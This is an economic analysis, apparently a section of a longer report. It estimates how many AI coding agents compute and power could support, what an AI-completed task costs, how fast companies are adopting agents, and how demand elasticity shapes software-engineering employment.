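The best models are larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per token, and Epoch guesses that half of that price is profit while Kimi sells at cost, so GPT-5.5 needs perhaps 3.75 times as much computing per token. But computing capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, which nearly cancels the difference, so the table gives a fair estimate of how many agents of GPT-5.5's size could run at the end of 2026.

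Most of those chips are used for other work, such as chatbots, search and training. If coding got a tenth of them, between 1.4 million and 17 million agents could run at once across the two coding cases. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so they would work as many hours as 6 million to 71 million people on 40-hour weeks. The low end may be too low because Epoch treated every request as new, whereas an agent can often reuse computation from its previous step.

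Another method is to measure finished work instead of tokens. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimated that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 could do the work of 30 million experts at once, as many as there are software engineers in the world. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone. It warned that this doesn't mean 7 million lost jobs, since people can do many tasks that AI can't do however much computing power it has.

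There are probably enough chips for AI to do a large share of the world's coding, if AI were good enough and coding had priority over other uses. Competition for the chips is the harder problem. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as the supply. In mid-2025, about 47% of developers used AI every day. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees do, or as Apple allows some of its engineers to, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could supply 500 million tokens a second in long coding sessions.

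Newer chips especially help with running agents. According to an index that Epoch AI published in November 2026, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even the 4.6-fold increase is less than half the growth in use. Anthropic has already cut quotas at busy times of day, and Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise.

### What a finished task costs

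An AI engineer also has to be worth its price. Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours at $80 an hour, or $640. An AI attempt costs $60, an engineer spends 2 hours checking the result, and the attempt succeeds 70% of the time. If the company retries until it succeeds, the average cost is

(60 + 2 × 80) / 0.7 = $314

The $80, the 2 hours and the 70% are illustrative, but the $60 is close to a real price. Epoch AI calculates that $300, which some Apple engineers may spend in a day, would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 at May 2026 prices, or $60 per million with the accompanying input included. An agent writing 35 tokens a second for 8 hours produces about a million tokens, so its day's work would cost about $60 with Opus 4.7 and $12 with Kimi K2.6.

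Retrying is optimistic, because when METR's agents fail a task once they usually fail it again. A more realistic company tries once and gives the failures to an engineer, which costs 60 + 160 + 0.3 × 640 = $412 on average. Either way, using AI is cheaper as long as one attempt plus its review costs less than the chance of success multiplied by the human cost. The table changes one thing at a time, except for the second row, which assumes that the cheaper model also succeeds less often:

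| Case | Retry until it succeeds | Try once, then use an engineer | Engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $314 | $412 | $640 |
| Kimi K2.6 at $12, 50% success | $344 | $492 | $640 |
| Five agents on the task, $300 | $657 | $652 | $640 |
| Review takes 5 hours | $657 | $652 | $640 |
| 30% success | $733 | $668 | $640 |
| Engineer costs $15 an hour | $129 | $126 | $120 |

With the other numbers fixed, AI stops being cheaper than an engineer when its success rate falls below 34%, an attempt costs more than $288, checking takes more than about 4 hours 50 minutes, or engineers cost less than about $17 an hour. The same model at the same price could therefore save money in California but not where engineers earn much less.

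Human review makes up $160 of the $220 cost of each attempt. If the AI were free, a finished task would still cost $229 with retries, so reducing review time saves more than cheaper chips would. These figures leave out mistakes that the reviewer misses, and one such mistake in a bank's payment system could cost far more than the whole task.

The price of a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Prices for the best models could still rise while chips are scarce, but they would have to rise nearly fivefold to reverse the result of the starting example.

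Heavy use is more likely to make AI cost more than people. By August, OpenAI's heaviest users had reached $7,500 a day, on one reading of the company's data. That would pay for 125 agents working an 8-hour day at $60 each, or nearly 12 engineers at $640 each. A company that spends this much is paying for speed, or for work that it couldn't hire enough people to do, rather than saving on wages.

### Electricity

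Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity use. The agency's November outlook projects roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

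Data centres' share of electricity use is higher in the United States than the global 3%. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, projects a share of 9% to 17% for the same year.

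Smith and colleagues start from the chips that companies plan to buy and work out how much electricity those chips would use. They don't model shortages of grid power, so their figure is what the chips would need if every data centre could get a grid connection.

Many AI data centres can't get a grid connection quickly. A large one can be built and running in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while grid expansion and approval for new power stations take longer. Fewer than 100 planned AI projects would together need 50 GW, about as much as Britain's peak demand, 金融界 reports. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the area's current peak demand.

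Developers are therefore trying to generate their own electricity. Research cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* found that about a third of planned American data centres would generate power on site, mostly from gas. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of these projects. The projects need turbines, and worldwide orders for gas turbines jumped by 70% in 2025. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid. A data centre's demand can swing by half within a second, so a site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone would require. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

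Transformers and other electrical equipment are under strain too. The power AI servers draw in a given space rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. A few producers, notably in China, supply some of the materials.

Local opposition to data centre projects is also growing, according to the IEA, as is concern about energy prices and the environment. Developers can look elsewhere, and EPRI sees new capacity appearing outside the traditional centres, where companies seem to be looking for power and land. But each move takes time, and people in the new locations may have the same concerns.

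### Whether power runs short before 2030

People who expect power to hold AI back this decade can point to that mismatch in building times. More money doesn't narrow it much, because when developers bid against each other for the same turbines, prices rise before output does. The IEA says bottlenecks have made the fastest growth scenarios for the next few years less likely, despite booming investment. It also expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last at least until the end of 2027, so some projects with enough power may still lack chips.

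The other side can point to how much companies have built anyway. The capacity of the large AI data centres that the IEA tracks by satellite grew tenfold in two years, according to 金融界. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI, so companies can afford to pay much more for it. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

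The IEA's projection allows a rough estimate of how much slower computing power would grow. It projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow 25% a year. When OpenAI's data centre power tripled, its computing power rose about fourfold, so computing power per watt rose by about a third. If efficiency improved that much every year, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. In 2025, however, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, which suggests that each unit of electricity supported twice as much computing. Part of that gain reflects timing, since chips installed in December hardly affect the year's consumption. If the whole gain were real and repeated every year, computing power would grow 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as recent chip sales.

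A stock that grows 1.7-fold a year takes about two years to triple, so it grows about half as fast as one that triples every year. This matches the middle column of the slowdown table, where AI's ability to complete tasks that take a person a working year is delayed by seven months at a 50% success rate and 16 months at 80%. Power is therefore more likely to slow AI progress before 2030 than to stop it, and the delay is shorter than the gap between forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder. The delay could be much longer if investors lost confidence, because the companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds alone.

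Running AI engineers would take less electricity than these totals suggest. If half an H100-hour replaces an hour of expert work, the 10 GW that powered all AI chips in January 2026 would be enough to do the work of every software engineer in the world. But *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out that nobody has measured well how many tokens a unit of useful work takes. If an hour of expert work takes five H100-hours instead, the same work would need 100 GW, twice as much as the planned projects that alarmed the IEA.

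Software engineering would probably be one of the last uses of AI to run short of computing power. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, with coding as its main example, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

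## How fast companies hand engineering work to AI

Even if there are enough chips to run many AI engineers, each company still has to decide to give them work. Published figures for the share of companies or engineers using AI range from about a quarter to 90%, largely because they measure different things. Using AI can mean that a company has bought a licence, that its engineers use the tool every day, that they hand it whole tasks, or that managers have rebuilt their teams around it, and each of these can be common while the next is still rare.

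### From a licence to a reorganised team

Official business surveys come closest to measuring the first stage. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% said yes in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports an average of 40.7% over six surveys for businesses with at least 250 employees.

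A company counts as using AI in the survey if just one employee asks a chatbot to draft an advert, and a five-person bakery counts as much as a bank. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services. Broadening the question raised the share of companies reporting AI use from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

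In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were actively using AI, a much higher share than in the Census data. Company size can't explain the whole gap, because the Census figure is only 41% even for the largest businesses. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

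Engineers use it far more. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July, found that 68% used coding agents at work every day and 90% at least once a week. *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 people by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that only 37% used them daily, up from 14% in 2025. That sample includes students and executives, but even among full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application, daily use was only 40%. Neither survey is an unbiased measure of the profession. JetBrains sells programming tools, though it weighted the answers to correct for familiarity with its products, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*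 (2026).

Revenue from coding tools doesn't show how many engineers depend on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. That much could come from about a million people paying $200 a month, or from about 1,300 people spending $7,500 every working day, as OpenAI's heaviest users apparently do. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% by the middle of the year, so sales have presumably grown a lot since February.

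Delegating whole tasks is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In a typical session, the person gave instructions about four times, and Claude took around ten actions after each one.

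The analysis leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, where delegation is probably most complete. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers some of this use. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API, which lets a company's own programs call Claude directly, as automation, compared with about 50% of use in the ordinary Claude app. By February 2026 coding was moving from the app to the API, The Decoder reports, so the session data probably understate how much companies delegate. But the 77% covers only the work that companies chose to send to Claude, which is an unknown share of all their engineering. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

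Nobody publishes a percentage for the last stage, reorganising teams. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around the AI. Because the interviews were with Anthropic's own customers, they can show what reorganising looks like, but not how common it is. The most extreme case on record is Anthropic itself. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August its agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour worked by an employee. They also found that hiring managers had begun to put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

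### What slows companies down

Old code is often the first obstacle. A company's billing system may be 30 years old, and the person who knew why it rounds some amounts down may have retired. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which AI tools struggled with a project's internal interfaces, business rules and history. Agents can also reduce the delay this causes. In SWE-chat, a collection of agent sessions that open-source developers chose to share, people asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. An agent can usually work out what an old program does. If nobody recorded who still depends on the program, that is harder for an agent to find out, and some companies find out only by switching the program off.

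The next limit is how quickly engineers can review the agents' code. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, imagines an agent that produces ten plausible changes an hour. If an engineer takes half an hour to check each one, a single agent keeps five reviewers busy. A company can review less, which is probably right for an internal dashboard but dangerous for a payment system. In the SWE-chat data, commits that developers left almost entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone.

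Some of the worry about security and accuracy is fading. The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents fell from 56% to 44% in about a year, and the share for accuracy fell from 57% to 47%. Liability is different because it doesn't depend on how reliable the model usually is. If a bank's software loses customers' money, the bank has to put it right, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Its managers therefore want to limit what an agent can access and keep records of what it did. Bhati considers these controls the least mature part of today's agent systems and increasingly the bottleneck for large companies.

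Tacit knowledge, meaning what staff know but have never written down, also slows the handover of work to AI. An experienced engineer knows which customer will complain if a report changes, but an agent doesn't unless she tells it. Anthropic's session data give some idea of how much a user's expertise helps. When Claude rated the user a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. The comparison controls for the type and value of the work, but Claude may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well. If the effect is real, a company that loses its experienced people also gets less out of its agents.

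People most often attribute delays to procurement and regulation, but the evidence is mixed. In April, 55% of Stack Overflow's respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking and 17% in energy. Payment start-ups and banks do similar work, so older systems and stricter supervision seem to explain the gap between them. But government, at 35%, was ahead of banking, and internet and telecoms companies were level with it. With 1,100 respondents spread over more than a dozen industries, some of these differences may be noise. 63% of full-stack developers disagreed that their employer's IT or security policy was a barrier. Getting a tool approved may take a company months, but approval doesn't seem to be what keeps most engineers from delegating more once they have the tool.

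### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Better models should shorten several of these delays, but two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that the most important ones would remain. They divide the job into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan by designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, integrating it with other systems and maintaining it. Engineers also have to understand the code and the business well enough to do all three. AI has shrunk the second layer, but they argue that the first and third are hard to automate for reasons that more capable models won't remove.

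The first premise is that writing code was never the bottleneck, because it takes up less than half of most engineers' week. In a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, reading and writing code took about 15% of a typical day, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The second is that faster coding therefore hasn't sped up the whole job by much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Wladawsky-Berger gives 20% for agents that work alongside the developer.

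The argument depends most on the third premise, because it concerns the future. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will be able to take over more and more decisions. But they argue that once every company can delegate a decision, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They see no end to this, because software keeps getting more complex. They also argue that human teams have to answer for the software they deliver, and that society can keep it that way through law and professional norms even if AI becomes technically good enough. The engineer would then resemble a crane operator, who controls the machine but does none of the lifting. A slide Narayanan used in July, described by Fortune (2026), shows the deciding and delivering layers growing as the middle one shrinks.

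Voss (2026), in *We are all Product Engineers now*, gives nearly the opposite forecast for delivery. Voss, who works on evaluating AI, agrees that agents are still mediocre at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring software, but sees "nothing structural" that would keep them that way. Voss expects AI to take over review and maintenance first, then shipping code to production and scaling it up, and describes deciding what customers want and what counts as good as "possibly safe" from AI.

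Agents have recently moved in that direction, from a low base. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%. Yet only 20% of developers who use AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, compared with 67% who used it to write code in areas they knew well, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Just 7% trusted AI with important work decisions, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

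Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly claim that they would expect this, but one would also expect it if Voss were right and it were still early. The GitHub study doesn't settle the question either. It shows where the bottleneck was with the agents of the time, but it can't show whether the next generation will remove it. Part of the case for human delivery rests on AI's limited ability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is too unreliable today for teams to ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it, and better models can improve reliability.

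Accountability is the stronger part of the argument, but it requires only that some people stay in charge, possibly fewer than now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers spend 30% of their time deciding, 40% executing and 30% delivering. If AI takes over all the execution, the same work needs 60% of the original hours. If it also takes over two-thirds of delivery, leaving engineers to investigate the risky changes and sign off the rest, the work needs 40%. In both cases, a named person is still responsible for every release. The number of engineers needed then depends on how much more software people want, and on whether engineers really do spend the freed time on deciding.

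### Overtaking the slow companies

AI can spread even if some slow companies don't change, because faster ones can take their customers. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so such competitors already exist. Stack Overflow found that the share of respondents working in one-person organisations rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. Some of them may be running viable companies with a team of AI agents, while others may have lost their jobs and started freelancing.

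But overtaking takes time too. A start-up with 1% of a market that doubles its sales relative to everyone else's each year, which is exceptionally fast, needs 6.6 years to reach half the market. It might happen sooner where the product is software and customers can switch quickly. But most software engineers work at companies that sell something else. To displace a supermarket chain's engineers this way, an AI-first rival would have to beat the chain at selling groceries, and cheaper software is only a small part of that.

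### Electric motors in factories

The usual historical comparison is factory electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and more than three-quarters by 1929. The economic historian Paul David used this history in a 1990 paper to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

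In steam-powered factories, one big engine turned long shafts that drove every machine by belts. When owners switched to electricity, many at first just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. This layout required new factories, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked. Manufacturing productivity didn't start growing rapidly until the 1920s.

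A company that gives agents to a team but keeps the same people, the same meetings and the same reviewer for every change is a bit like a factory owner who switched from steam to electric power but kept the old drive shafts. In Anthropic's interviews, the best results often came from reorganising, which fits this comparison.

Electrification is a poor guide to how hard it is to switch to AI. An engineer can install a coding agent in minutes, without waiting for a building to wear out. The agent can also help rewrite old software that hinders its use, whereas a motor couldn't help redesign a factory. These differences suggest that AI should spread much faster than electric motors did. But factory owners didn't have to trust a motor's judgement, and much of today's caution about agents concerns what they might do unsupervised. The history of electrification offers no evidence of how quickly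 that caution will fade.

### What adoption adds to a forecast

A simple S-shaped curve turns all this into dates. Let p be the share of companies that delegate most of their coding to AI:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when the share reaches 50%, and k sets how fast it rises. The share is 10% when k(t − t₀) is −2.2 and 90% when it is 2.2, so rising from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k years. If that takes five years, k is 0.88 per year, and if it takes two years, k is 2.2 per year.

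Suppose that AI good enough for ordinary companies exists in January 2028, and that the most eager 10% delegate most of their coding by then. The table shows when the others would follow, at those two speeds and at four that fit real data:

| Speed of adoption | k | 10% to 90% | Half of companies | 90% of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year climb | 2.2 | 2 years | January 2029 | January 2030 |
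| Daily agent use, Stack Overflow, 2025 to 2026 | 1.4 | 3 years | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 |
| Five-year climb | 0.88 | 5 years | Mid-2030 | January 2033 |
| Any AI use, US businesses with 250 or more employees | 0.7 | 6 years | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |
| Any AI use, all US businesses | 0.5 | 9 years | Spring 2032 | Autumn 2036 |
| Electric motors in US factories | 0.14 | 31 years | 2043 | 2059 |

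With the two-year climb, half of companies are delegating engineering work to AI one year after the technology is ready. With the five-year climb, that takes two and a half years. The two climbs reach 90% of companies three years apart, a larger gap than the one between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August dates for the Automated Coder. If only 1% of companies are delegating when the technology is ready, the two-year climb takes 1.1 years longer and the five-year climb 2.7 years longer.

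The estimate of k for all US businesses is surprisingly steady. On the old Census question, AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which also gives a k of about 0.5. But the Census figures include many firms that employ no engineers and may have little use for AI. Daily use of agents is more relevant to engineering work, and the data fit a three-year climb, though they come from only two surveys. Using AI in a business and using agents daily are also both easier steps than handing over whole tasks, so neither measure sets a firm limit on how slowly delegation could spread.

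The curve assumes that every company will eventually delegate most of its coding to AI. If regulated companies never do and the share levels off at 70%, the five-year curve reaches half of all companies about seven months later and never reaches 90%. The curve also treats the speed of adoption as fixed, but a model that can untangle a company's old code would make k larger. Finally, the curve counts companies, but displacement depends on how many engineers work at them. Large companies employ a disproportionate number of engineers and are adopting AI faster than small ones, so half of all engineers could be working at companies that delegate most of their coding well before half of all companies delegate that much.

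## Why cheaper software can mean more or fewer engineers

A company that hands most of its coding to AI needs less of its engineers' time for each piece of software. But the number of engineers it employs also depends on how much more software it builds when software costs less. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

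### From output per engineer to jobs

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives the link between productivity and jobs from two equations. One engineer produces an amount A of software in a year and earns a wage w. If competition forces companies to charge only what software costs them, the price is p = w/A. Customers buy an amount D(p) at that price, so the number of engineers is L = D(p)/A.

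Now suppose AI multiplies A by g. The price falls to 1/g of its old level and customers buy g^ε times as much, where ε is the elasticity. Each engineer also produces g times as much, so employment changes by a factor of

g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

| Output per engineer (g) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.88 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 2x | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 5x | 0.45 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 10x | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |

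A bigger productivity gain is therefore worse for engineers if ε is below 1 and better for them if it is above 1.

The g in the formula is finished software per engineer, which has grown much less than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the GitHub study behind Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, found that AI tools raised commits by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50% and releases by 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that some of the gain was also lost at 718 firms, where agents led to slower reviews and more changes that needed revision. The first row of the table fits the tools in these studies better than the last.

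The formula also assumes that customers get the whole saving. Suppose output per engineer doubles but the price falls by only a quarter, because the seller keeps half the saving or because half the price pays for servers and marketing. At ε = 1.5, employment then falls to 0.77 of its old level instead of rising to 1.41. Keeping the number of jobs level would require an elasticity of 2.4. The assumption matters less for a supermarket chain that builds software for its own use, since it keeps the saving and can spend it on more software.

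The other big assumption is that each additional piece of software needs as much human work as the rest. This is reasonable while AI assists engineers, but less so as it takes over whole tasks.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation takes some tasks away from people, which is the displacement effect. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more and companies need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks may also appear in which people have an advantage over machines. In their framework, this reinstatement effect always raises the demand for labour.

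The formula includes the first two effects. Dividing by g represents displacement, and g^ε represents the productivity effect. If AI does a task only slightly more cheaply than an engineer, the engineer loses the task, but the price barely falls, so there is little extra demand to make up for the lost work. The formula leaves out new tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate how these effects have changed. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. So new tasks don't always appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

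### Industries that hired for decades and then shrank

Bessen's history of American cotton, steel and cars shows that an industry can have ε above 1 in one period and below 1 in another. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry hired more workers. Productivity kept rising later, but the number of production workers making broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes this decline partly to foreign trade but mostly to technology and changing demand.

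His rough estimates of the elasticity fall a long way in all three industries:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys one set of clothes. When cloth gets cheaper, she buys a second set, and eventually curtains. Once she has everything she wants made of cloth, she buys hardly any more even if the price falls again.

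The same could happen with software, and AI could make it happen much faster. For one common demand curve in Bessen's model, the exponential, the elasticity is proportional to the price, so it halves whenever the price does. Suppose software had such a curve and an elasticity of 3 today (an invented number):

| Output per engineer, compared with today | Elasticity at that point | Employment, compared with today |
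|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3 | 1 |
| 2x | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4x | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 8x | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| 16x | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 32x | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Employment more than doubles and then falls below where it started. In cotton, a thirtyfold rise in productivity took about a century. If output per engineer grew by 6% a year, reaching the fourfold row would take 24 years. But if AI took the industry to the last row in ten years, many people hired in the boom could lose their jobs in their thirties.

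Bessen expected elasticities to change little over the ten or twenty years after he wrote, if AI kept automating the same kinds of work as earlier computers had. He also acknowledged that demand would become less elastic if AI cut costs rapidly. Cloth may be a poor model for software, though, because people keep inventing new kinds of software, and each can create demand that the old demand curve didn't include.

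### No good estimate for software

Nobody seems to have a trustworthy estimate of ε for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether cheaper development will increase demand more than proportionally.

The most relevant figures come from *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026). American software output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output has grown by about 9.3% a year. Incomes also grew in those years and companies moved their business online, so falling prices may not explain all of the growth in demand. If they do, the price elasticity of demand is 9.3/6.0, or about 1.6. If demand would have grown by 4% a year at constant prices, the elasticity is (9.3 − 4)/6.0, or about 0.9. In that case, productivity growth was eliminating jobs while other sources of demand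 replaced them.

Bessen points out that output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025 while the number of developers kept growing. He doesn't calculate an elasticity, but he finds it hard to see why another 50% gain from AI would reduce that number. Developer jobs have kept growing since ChatGPT's release, though by a Federal Reserve estimate they have grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than before. His argument is persuasive for a gain of 50%, but a tenfold gain would take prices far outside the range his data cover.

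Labour economists have studied a related number, the percentage by which companies hire more engineers when wages fall by 1%. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015), in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, cite estimates of 1.2% to 2.2% for engineers and about 3% for scientists with doctorates. They couldn't measure it for computer scientists because they needed an increase in the number of workers that wasn't caused by demand, and most foreign computer scientists come to the United States because a company there wants to hire them. They instead assumed a range of 1.3% to 4.0%.

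All of these numbers are above 1, which is mildly encouraging for engineers. But when engineers' wages fall, companies also hire them in place of other workers or foreign contractors. That raises the wage elasticity even if demand for software doesn't grow.

### How much software people still want

Optimists think demand for software is far from satisfied. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss points to dentists, schools and government departments that have bad websites because they can't afford better ones at current prices, and to small businesses that run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. Voss calls demand over the next ten years "for practical purposes infinite", and cites developers' high pay as evidence.

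The examples are better than the argument about pay. High salaries show that software is valuable and engineers are scarce at today's prices, but cotton also had large unmet demand in 1810. Collie (2026), who runs a small data and AI firm, offers some anecdotal support for the examples in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, reporting that the firm took on a developer for the first time this year.

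Demirer and colleagues have broader but less encouraging evidence. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, to a lesser extent, Google Play. But total use of the new applications in their first three months was no higher than for earlier batches, and a growing share found almost no audience. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Consumers also have limited time for apps. A dentist's booking system doesn't compete for that time, and the study doesn't cover software that companies buy or build for themselves, so the unmet demand Voss describes could still exist.

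AI can also reduce demand for particular products. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, which both laid off workers after people began asking AI instead.

### When AI can do the remaining work too

Even if Voss is right about demand, more software means more jobs for engineers only if engineers do some of the additional work. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), cheaper production raises employment only if demand responds strongly to price and the technology is a poor substitute for the worker.

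The second condition seems to hold today. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, such as review, so more AI-written code achieves little without more people to handle it. But that estimate comes from a period when people did most of the reviewing, so it may not hold once AI reviews code well.

Suppose a company completes 100 projects a year, each takes 100 hours of work, and people do half of that work, or 5,000 hours in total. If AI improves until people do only 5% of each project, and the company completes five times as many projects, human work halves to 500 × 5, or 2,500 hours. Output would have to rise tenfold to keep human work at 5,000 hours.

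Human work can shrink even when elasticity is above 1. With invented prices of $80 for an hour of an engineer's work and $10 for the same work done by AI, the cost of a project falls from $4,500 to $1,350, or 3.3-fold. A fivefold rise in output then implies an elasticity of 1.3, but half the human work still disappears, because the price now includes the cost of AI and so falls by less than the human hours do.

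Each further step is harder to make up for:

| Human hours per project | Cost of a project | Elasticity needed to keep total human work constant over that step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $4,500 | – |
| 25 | $2,750 | 1.4 |
| 5 | $1,350 | 2.3 |
| 1 | $1,070 | 6.9 |
| 0 | $1,000 | No elasticity is enough |

Cutting human time on a project from five hours to one removes 80% of the human work but only 21% of the cost, so customers have little reason to buy more. If AI were cheaper, human time would make up more of the price, and the same cut would lower the price by a larger percentage. With AI at $1 an hour, demand would need an elasticity of 1.6 to keep total human hours from falling. In the last row, demand no longer affects employment, as Bessen also recognises, because AI does all the additional work.

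Engineers may get little warning before those last rows. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas, explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's output is the product of how well the worker does each task, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. If AI takes over one of a worker's ten tasks and does it as well as she did, she has 11% more time for each of the other nine. In the model, she then does each of them 11% better, and the gains multiply to raise her output 2.6-fold. Few real jobs gain that much from a little more time, but automating some of an engineer's tasks could plausibly make her more valuable.

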